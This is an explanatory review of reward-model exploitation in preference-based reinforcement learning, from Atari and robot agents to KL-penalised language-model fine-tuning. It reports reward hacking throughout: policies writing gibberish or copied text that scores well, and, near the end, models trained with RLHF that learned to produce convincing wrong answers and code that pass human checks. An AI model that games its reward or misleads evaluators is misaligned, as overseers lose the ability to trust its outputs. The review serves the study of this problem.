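With 100 to 4,000 oracle labels per task, STAR reached 94% of the performance of SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over six tasks. MRN, a 2022 method, reached 70%, PEBBLE 53% and SURF 43%. When Bai and colleagues removed both of STAR's additions, the softened labels and the policy penalty, success on Window Open fell from 65% to 10%. Removing only the softened labels lowered it to 50%, and removing only the policy penalty lowered it to 41%.

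They also compared the Q-function's estimates on Cheetah with the true return of the current policy. SURF overestimated the return by 32%, MRN by 25% and STAR by 7%. This is the closest any of these papers comes to measuring exploitation, because a reward model that assigns too much reward to the agent's behaviour would inflate the estimate. But an error in the Q-function would too, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. A learned reward also has no natural scale, so the percentages depend on how the researchers scaled it to match the true reward.

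STAR's advantage was smaller with human labels. On eight standard offline tasks with human labels, it averaged 75 points, compared with 72 for the strongest alternative. On four robot-arm tasks, it did slightly worse than another method. The researchers also taught simulated robots four new skills, including a backflip, with 50 human labels each, but these have no scores.

Some recent work includes physical robots. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips that are easier for people to judge and steers exploration towards behaviour they prefer, and it reports faster learning in simulation and on real robot tasks. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses Google's Gemini model to label preferences and trains the policy directly on them, including for a real robot arm. This leaves no learned reward to exploit, but the policy can still learn errors from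 Gemini's labels. To try to limit this, the method randomly disables parts of the network during training.

### Lower label costs or less exploitation?

Label-efficient methods could reduce exploitation indirectly. Exploration gives the reward model a wider range of behaviour to learn from, and relabelling past experience immediately stops rewarding a loophole once the reward model has been corrected. Researchers could also use the labels they save to check the agent late in training.

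In practice, labeling often stops early. PEBBLE's budget of 1,400 labels on Walker and Cheetah runs out after ten batches, or about 200,000 steps. Any later training uses a frozen reward model but, unlike in the 2018 experiment, keeps the original agent. PEBBLE's final results show no sign of a collapse, which suggests that freezing the reward model is less dangerous when the agent stays the same, at least on tasks like these.

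B-Pref compared a constant labelling rate with rates that rose or fell during training and found no large differences on most tasks. This also hints that the agents did not often discover new loopholes late in training, since such discoveries should have made later labels more valuable.

But these tasks may offer few loopholes. B-Pref uses frequent rewards and direct measurements of the robot's body because rare rewards and camera images add difficulties. The 2018 collapses with frozen reward models occurred in three Atari games played from images, two of which had very rare rewards.

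Protecting a reward model against wrong labels can also conflict with protecting it against exploitation. When an agent discovers a loophole, the first correct labels against it contradict the reward model, just as wrong labels would. Suppose the model gives a clip of the exploit a total 8 points higher than a clip of ordinary good behaviour, which implies a 0.03% chance that a labeller prefers the ordinary clip. If the labeller does prefer it, RIME reverses the label and trains the model to favour the exploit even more. The 2017 correction has a milder form of this problem. With a gap of 8, a contradicting label has less than 1% of its usual effect on the reward model. Under either method, labels would still correct the model normally if it overrated the exploit only slightly, so much depends on how soon a labeller sees the exploit.

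The main experiments in *PEBBLE*, *B-Pref*, *SURF*, *RIME* and *STAR* don't test whether the reward model would work for a new agent, because they evaluate it only through the agent that learned alongside it. *B-Pref* and *STAR* also plot the learned reward against the true one, and the two match reasonably well, but the plots cover only that same agent's behaviour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine in depth whether the learned rewards hold up in new environments. Training a new agent on each finished reward model, as McKinney and colleagues did, would take more computing time but no new labels.

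## Why did language-model training turn to a penalty for leaving the pretrained model?

The Atari and robot agents mostly started from random weights and had to learn everything from the learned reward. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, so it already writes fluently when training on a learned reward begins. That later training is called fine-tuning, and the policy is the network that chooses the next token.

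Researchers can copy the pretrained network, freeze the copy and use it as a reference policy. The KL penalty is a cost on how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given prompt, let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the trained policy produces the output *y*, and *ρ*(*y*) the probability that the reference produces it. Then

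$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. A policy that drops half of what the reference would write and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it writes only outputs that, taken together, the reference would produce one time in a million, the divergence is at least 13.8 nats.

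### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

An early version of the penalty comes from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered and got stuck on repeated notes, so they fine-tuned it with a reward based on rules from a composition textbook. Because they considered the rules an incomplete description of good music, they also kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for moving away from it, to preserve what it had learned from real songs. They borrowed the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory.

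The share of notes in overly repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. Jaques and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on the rules alone. The frozen copy gave this network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as for random choices among the 38 options. The network had lost what it learned from songs, though the listening test didn't include its melodies.

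The same paper applied the method to text codes for drug-like molecules. The researchers noticed that a network could exploit their reward by repeating the code for nitrogen or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added special penalties against both. The fine-tuned network still produced simpler molecules with more carbon, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The researchers explained this partly by the fact that the pretrained network already assigned carbon a high probability. A penalty for leaving the pretrained network does little to prevent an exploit that the pretrained network would often produce anyway.

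Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the penalty in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* to train chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges with people. Their algorithm estimated how much future reward each word would bring, and such estimates tend to be too high for words that the data rarely cover. An agent that can practise during training can correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing what reward it gets. These chatbots couldn't practise, so the researchers used the penalty to keep them near language that the data covered.

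The reward combined signs of a good conversation, such as cheerful replies and laughter from the user, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, in sentences that made little sense. With the penalty, it became polite and cheerful. People gave the best version with the penalty 14.7 out of 35 in total, and a basic version without it 11.9. However, the penalty only limited the damage from a poor reward, and the fine-tuned chatbots did not get better quality ratings than the pretrained model they had started from.

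Both papers used hand-written rewards. The step to reward models fitted to preference labels came from OpenAI.

### The objective and its optimum

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on four tasks. Two were to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and two were to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. The team included several researchers from the Atari projects, and they credit the penalty to both papers by Jaques and colleagues. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. A reward model built on the same pretrained network learned from these choices, and the policy then trained on

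$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the learned reward for the whole output, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is *β* times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It encourages varied outputs, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and on the story tasks it defines part of the goal. For those tasks, labellers were asked to judge only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

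The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels *ρ* and leaves

$$\text{average of } R = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

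Training can't change *Z*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when *π* equals *π*\*. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each output's reference probability by *e* to the power of *r*/*β* and rescales the results.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. The reference model produces a good answer with probability 0.5, a useless answer with probability 0.4999, and an exploit with probability 0.0001. The reward model correctly scores the good answer at 1 and the useless answer at 0, but it scores the exploit at 5 when its true reward is 0.

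| *β* | Good answer | Useless answer | Exploit | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 50% | 49.99% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.09% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.8% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 8% | 34% | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.001% | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.001 |

At first, weakening the penalty improves the policy by shifting probability from the useless answer to the good one. Below a *β* of about 0.47, the exploit becomes more likely than the good answer, and the true reward collapses while the learned reward keeps rising. In general, an exploit becomes more likely than an ordinary output when its advantage in learned reward exceeds *β* times the logarithm of how many times less likely it is under the reference. Here the exploit is 5,000 times less likely than the good answer and scores 4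 points higher, so the threshold is 4 / log 5,000, or about 0.47.

The penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate. The exploit still scores 5 in every row, and the policy avoids it only because the pretrained model gave it a low probability.

### How strong the penalty was in practice

The values of *β* in real training look tiny. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03, with the learned reward scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the pretrained model's outputs. If one summary scores one standard deviation higher than another, the formula multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 300 trillion.

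But improbability also builds up quickly over a text. Suppose each token of some gibberish is 100 times less likely than a token of ordinary prose. Over 75 tokens, the maximum length of these summaries, the gibberish is 10¹⁵⁰ times less likely. To make up for this at a *β* of 0.03, it would have to score more than ten standard deviations higher than the ordinary summary. An exploit that differs from good text in only a few words needs a much smaller advantage in score.

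Training also usually stops short of the optimal policy. In a test with a known reward, the researchers found that a significant gap from the optimum remained after two million outputs, the number they used in their main experiments. Some of the protection against reward model exploitation may therefore come from limited training rather than the penalty.

The penalty's strength is hard to set in advance because runs with the same *β* can end up at quite different distances from the reference. On the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted *β* during training to aim for a fixed distance, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), lists three policies trained on the same reward model from the same starting point. They ended 3.8 nats from the reference with a *β* of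 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07 and 19 nats with 0.05, so halving *β* increased the distance fivefold.

### Why the Atari agents had no such anchor

Atari had no reference policy worth staying close to, although a KL penalty was mathematically possible. The game responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the game's transition probabilities cancel out of the KL calculation and only the action probabilities remain.

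The Atari agents could choose among 18 actions, and an untrained agent picks among them more or less at random. Under a uniformly random reference, every sequence of 25 actions has the same probability, about 1 in 2 × 10³¹. A skilful rally in Pong is exactly as improbable as an endless series of near misses in Montezuma's Revenge. The divergence from such a reference at each step is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{random}) = \log 18 - \text{entropy of } \pi$$

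so the penalty only rewards the agent for acting less predictably. In terms of the three outputs above, *ρ* would be the same for the good answer and the exploit, and the exploit would win at any strength of the penalty because it has the higher learned reward.

Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with TRPO, which limits the KL divergence between each policy and the one just before it. This restricts the size of each update but not the total change, so after a thousand small updates the policy may be very different from the original.

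Unlike the 2017 agents, those of Ibarz and colleagues were partly constrained to play sensibly. They first learned to imitate an expert's recordings, and their training objective kept a term that favours the expert's moves. However, the term applies only to screens in the recordings, so it does not penalise an agent for acting strangely in a new situation. A KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, including outputs that nobody has seen before.

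The expert recordings would also have provided only a modest reference policy. Ibarz and colleagues found that in every game except Private Eye, agents that only imitated the expert did worse than agents that also learned from preferences. Keeping an agent very close to the imitator would have prevented some of that improvement. They also tried phasing out the imitation term during training and saw no significant gain, which suggests that the term wasn't limiting their agents much.

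### A penalty that the agent could exploit

Tien and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to their simulated robot tasks to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the reward model's training data. They had to estimate the divergence because that data was a collection of runs, without a policy that could assign a probability to each new action.

They used a discriminator, a network trained to tell two kinds of data apart. In this case, it had to distinguish moments in the reward model's training data from moments in the behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward. If a discriminator is perfect, its output *D* for a state *s* and an action *a* is the logarithm of how much more common that moment is under the policy than in the training data, and averaging *D* over the policy's behaviour gives the KL divergence. The robot then trained on

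$$\text{learned reward}(s,a) - \lambda\,D(s,a)$$

The researchers tried values of *λ* from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and both performance and reward misidentification got worse. They attribute this to the agent exploiting the discriminator as well as the reward model.

The researchers trained the discriminator in advance and then froze it, so it had the same weakness as a frozen reward model. Suppose the discriminator had learned to recognise an arm that spins very fast. A new policy could produce another strange movement that appears in neither set of runs. If the discriminator happened to give that movement a strongly negative *D*, as it would for behaviour typical of the training data, the penalty would become a bonus and training would reinforce the movement through another false reward.

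With a language model, the ratio doesn't have to be estimated, because the reference network and the policy both give an exact probability for every token, even in text unlike anything the reference was trained on. The reference may still assign a high probability to bad text, as with the carbon chains. But the policy can't exploit text whose probability under the reference has been overestimated, because the penalty uses the probability the reference itself computes.

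The experiment by Tien and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against KL penalties in general, and they think other ways of adding one might work. For instance, they could have kept updating the discriminator on the policy's latest behaviour. This would have needed no new human labels, since a program can label the runs that came from the policy.

### Text without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues published a few samples from policies trained without the penalty. In this test, a network trained to recognise positive product reviews replaced human labellers. For one story excerpt, both published continuations contain the words "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

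They also tried replacing the penalty with a plain bonus for varied output. The text was slightly more varied but still gibberish. This helps to separate two of the purposes they gave for the penalty, because encouraging variety was not enough to preserve the language. Keeping the model close to the pretrained one must also have mattered. However, the evidence is only a handful of samples, with no human ratings.

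These samples don't quite fit the definition of reward model exploitation, because the review classifier also served as the true reward, and the gibberish scored well on it. The policy did badly only at writing coherent text, which the classifier did not measure and the penalty was meant to preserve.

An accident at OpenAI showed that the penalty can keep text fluent when the reward is wrong, but does not make the text acceptable. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also affected the penalty, and the policy was still drawn towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

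Stiennon and colleagues studied weaker penalties more systematically. They trained a series of policies with different values of *β* and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with lower human preference. This overoptimization, measured with real labellers, follows the same pattern as the table of three outputs above.

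### Online labels together with the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also collected online labels to limit distribution shift, much as the Atari researchers had. In these runs, they fitted the reward model before policy training and refitted it 19 times at intervals during training. For comparison, they trained other policies with a reward model fitted only to labels on the pretrained model's samples. Both versions used the KL penalty.

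On the story tasks, the source of the labels made no difference. People preferred the online and offline versions about equally often when each was trained on 5,000 labels. The researchers suggest that these tasks need very little data because a language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples.

On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, the online version beat the offline version in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, according to the paper's results. (The introduction gives 71% for Reddit and doesn't explain the difference.) The offline version often wrote inaccurate summaries. The online version's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain because training runs varied a lot. In one comparison, a policy trained with 60,000 online labels won only 40% of the time against one trained with 30,000.

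So training still needed online labels alongside the penalty, at least on the harder tasks. Even with both, the labellers' habits shaped the result. The summarisers learned to copy, taking 98% of their sentences straight from the source on news articles and 71% on Reddit. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time on news and 96% on Reddit, but they liked the article's first three sentences even better.

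The researchers saw two likely causes of the copying. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Labellers could also work faster by mainly checking whether sentences were copied. The KL penalty did little to prevent copying, presumably because a pretrained language model already copies some of the time. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying, as with the simulated hand that hovered in front of the ball.

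### Why OpenAI moved to batches

After this experience, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches. Researchers would label a batch of outputs from the pretrained model, fit the reward model, freeze it and train the policy. They would then label a batch from the new policy and repeat the cycle. The reasons they gave were practical:

- The online system ran labelling, reward model training and policy training together, so a bug in any one of them stopped everything.
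- It was hard to improve or debug one part without the others. The team often switched to offline training to find a problem and then switched back.
- Quality control was too slow. By the time the system had identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels could already be in the reward model.

The researchers considered poor labels the main limit on their results. On questions with four options, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40% of the time. Random answers would have agreed 25% of the time.

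Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches for the same reason. Slower labelling left them time to supervise labellers. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. On pairs of summaries from one of their models, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Judging a summary takes training, whereas in Atari a contractor with a page of instructions could usually tell whether a ship had exploded.

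Ziegler and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model more directly by having it share most of its weights with the policy. They hoped it would then improve along with the policy and stay hard to exploit, but they couldn't get this to work. The policy trained on two million outputs, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, and repeating these often enough to keep up with the policy caused overfitting. Ibarz and colleagues had also tried weight sharing, in Atari games, without a significant improvement.

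### Did the penalty replace new labels?

Ziegler and colleagues used online labels and the KL penalty in the same runs, and gave distribution shift as a reason for each. They cited software, debugging and label quality when they stopped labelling continuously. Stiennon and colleagues explain the penalty partly as a way to keep outputs close to those the reward model had seen, and labelling in batches as a way to get better labels. These papers therefore don't establish that language-model researchers replaced online labels with the penalty.

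The penalty plausibly made the move to batches safe, but this is an inference. With batches, the reward model stays frozen while a policy trains on it, and Atari agents persistently exploited the reward model under this condition. A penalty that keeps the policy near labelled outputs should reduce this risk. But neither paper compares batches with and without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown.

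New labels did not disappear either. They just arrived less often.

| System | Preference labels | Times the reward model was fitted | Tie to earlier behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 6,800 | About 500 | Imitation term on recorded screens |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online summaries | 60,000 | 20 | KL penalty |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | About 65,000 | 4 generations | KL penalty |

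Each of the four generations of reward models in the last row used all the labels collected up to that point. By the counts in the paper's appendix, only about 5% of the third generation's labels involved a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had stayed within 1.8 nats of its reference. The share rose to about 23% for the fourth generation, including more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies that had moved 9 or 19 nats away.

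The overoptimization test used a third-generation reward model. Its training labels covered very few outputs from policies that had moved far from their starting point, which may have made the decline steeper than it would have been with the final reward model. Stiennon and colleagues do not report the same test for the fourth generation.

Their final policies started again from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and were trained on the fourth-generation reward model. Training a new agent on a finished reward model had led to some of the worst failures in Atari, but it worked well here. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Several differences could explain this. The new policy started from a competent model, the penalty held it within 14 nats of that model, and the labels already covered policies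 that had started from a similar model and moved about as far from it.

Later developers also kept updating their reward models. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant describes updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human feedback. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected preference labels in weekly batches, including new labels on the latest model's outputs. Both developers also used a KL penalty.

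### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the optimal policy later became a training method. It can be turned round to express the learned reward in terms of the policy, as in the rearranged equation above. When two outputs answer the same prompt, the term with *Z* is the same for both and drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted probability that a person prefers output 1 is then

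$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_1-h_2)}}, \qquad h_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\rho(y_i)}$$

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the labels. It needs no separate reward model, but it still uses the reference policy. If *β* were zero, both values of *h* would be zero, and every prediction would be 50:50 regardless of the policy.

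Training without a reward model still requires new labels. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, argue that a fixed set of preferences covers only some of the possible responses, and that the rewards implied by the policy are unreliable for the rest. They therefore repeatedly generate responses, collect preferences from people or another AI model, and update the policy.

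Repetition helps only if the new responses differ from the old ones. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt adds nothing to the data. A strong KL penalty can contribute to this problem, because outputs that the reference considers improbable seldom appear and so seldom get a label. Their method, COPO, adds a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+\lambda}}$$

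where *N* is an estimate of how often similar responses to the prompt have already appeared in the data. With a *λ* of 1, the bonus falls from 1 for something new to 0.1 after 99 appearances. The researchers report better results than other iterated methods on two families of language models.

The bonus sends the model towards responses that nobody has judged, where the learned reward is least reliable, while the penalty keeps it near familiar text. The bonus makes sense if new labels follow soon, because labels for overrated responses then add corrections to the data. If nobody updates the reward model again, the bonus would encourage exploitation.

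### Setting the penalty to zero

Some recent training uses no KL penalty. When a language model learns to solve mathematical problems, a program can compare its final answer with the correct one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this check stays just as reliable when the policy moves away from the pretrained model, because the check was never fitted to that model's outputs. They set *β* to zero, which also saves the memory needed for the reference network. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues also drop the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

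This fits the second of the three purposes that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty, which was to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. That purpose no longer applies when there is no reward model, but the other two do. A program that checks only the final number gives full reward to a correct answer even if the working is faulty or unreadable, and without the penalty, training no longer pulls the working back towards ordinary language.

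## Which early findings carried over to language models?

The main problems from the Atari and robot experiments have recurred with language models: the learned reward rises while real performance falls, accurate reward models produce bad policies, and people approve of failures. The newer experiments are mostly larger and better measured, and they also show where language models differ from the earlier systems.

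### Higher scores and worse text

In the frozen Atari runs, the learned reward climbed while the game score dropped. Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges when they weakened the KL penalty. They published summaries from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 for their largest final policy. One summary, of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics, contains the phrase "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Most of the published samples describe someone doing something "stubbornly" and end with a plea such as "pls halp". The researchers point out that the summaries still convey the gist of each post.

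The overoptimised policy's pleas may have exploited a specific flaw in its reward model. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time. The policy had trained on an earlier reward model of the same size, which may have had the same bias.

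Tracing the whole curve in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, much as the Atari researchers used an oracle. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores and graded the results with the gold model.

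The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Larger reward models led to a higher peak, and more labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves make the gold score fall. Suppose the learned reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Responses with a learned reward 2 points above average would have gold scores only 1 point above average, but selecting for a higher learned reward would still improve them. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the labelled pairs, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped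 helping. Christiano and colleagues had also blamed distribution shift for the endless rallies in Pong.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs and varied its strength in one experiment. At a given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the learned reward but left the gold score unchanged. It also made training settle closer to the initial policy, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already slows the policy's movement by limiting the size of each update.

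They fitted a simple curve to the reinforcement learning results. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *α* reflects the initial gain and *β* how quickly it wears off. This gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. If researchers divide the same distance into *k* equal stages and fit a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of *βd* log *k*. It follows that the highest possible gold score, and the distance at which it occurs, would both be *k* times larger. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every stage, and the researchers expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

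Researchers still report reward model exploitation in language models. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score always leaves out part of what people want, and that long training exploits the omission. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two kinds of reward model fitted to the same preference data. One gave each response a single score, and the other compared responses on three scales. Their training method rescaled each of the three so that none could dominate. When training concentrated on one scale, the method automatically reduced that scale's weight and strengthened the KL penalty.

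The single-score version won 42% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the three-scale version won 57%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so these figures don't measure human preference. An older training method with the same three-scale reward model won only 39%, and its answers were twice as long, so the three-scale reward model was not enough by itself.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also treats overoptimization as a current problem, and traces it to noisy labels and to reward models that rely on cues such as length and style.

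### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Tien and colleagues' robots behaved badly even though their reward models predicted more than 92% of test labels. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding for language models, based on two reward models with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both are language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better response. The researchers trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, on each model's verdicts.

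The learned reward rose steadily in two runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

Lai and colleagues then checked how often a reward model chose the better reply for a bad reason. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly chooses the more sympathetic reply, but it does so because of the reply's bullet points. A policy trained on such choices could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

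| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with a bad reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with a bad reason, RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. A competing explanation is that Qwen3-14B may have helped because it belongs to the same series as the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a policy can do significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different line of models.

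Training a reward model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with a bad reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with a bad reason fell to 29.2%. They report that policies also did better when trained on a reward model that had been rewarded for both. Hwang and colleagues had similar success with reasons attached to robot labels.

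Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models and found that accuracy on their benchmark was a good guide to performance in best-of-*N* sampling, in which a program generates *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Accuracy also helped in choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning, but choosing the top scorer didn't guarantee a good policy. One likely reason is that best-of-*N* can only pick from responses the initial model writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make responses common that the initial model would almost never write. The benchmark can't include those responses before a policy has learned to write them.

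Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. But the reward models they tested all had the same design and gold labeller, so held-out performance may be more useful for comparing versions of one reward model than models from different developers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

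Accuracy figures also mean different things in the two settings. Tien and colleagues' main tests used an oracle that never contradicted itself, so a reward model could in principle reach 100%. People disagree about text, so no model can match all of their judgments. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. The drop could be due to distribution shift, or the summaries may have become harder to tell apart, since the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%.

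### Wrong answers that people accept

The robot hand's fake grasp showed that people can reward a convincing failure, but it was reported without numbers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a language model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks with known correct answers.

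In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it on two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments in this kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

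In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for this task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that people mostly try a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

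| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

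Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

The evaluators made an effort. They were paid more for correct judgments, used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so faulty training code can't explain the result.

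The trained models' outputs misled people in several ways. In the reading task, the initial model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, while the initial model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's.

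The evaluators' limited view probably mattered, as the camera angle did for the robot hand. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could check only parts of it. But the robot hand fooled the same people whose labels had trained its reward model, whereas the reward models in the reading task were trained on other people's judgments, so the policy had learned behavior that also fooled new evaluators.

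The results may not apply to people with more time or to current models, which are far more capable. The programming result also concerns a hand-written substitute for human judgment, not a learned reward. The results are still much stronger evidence than a single robot video.

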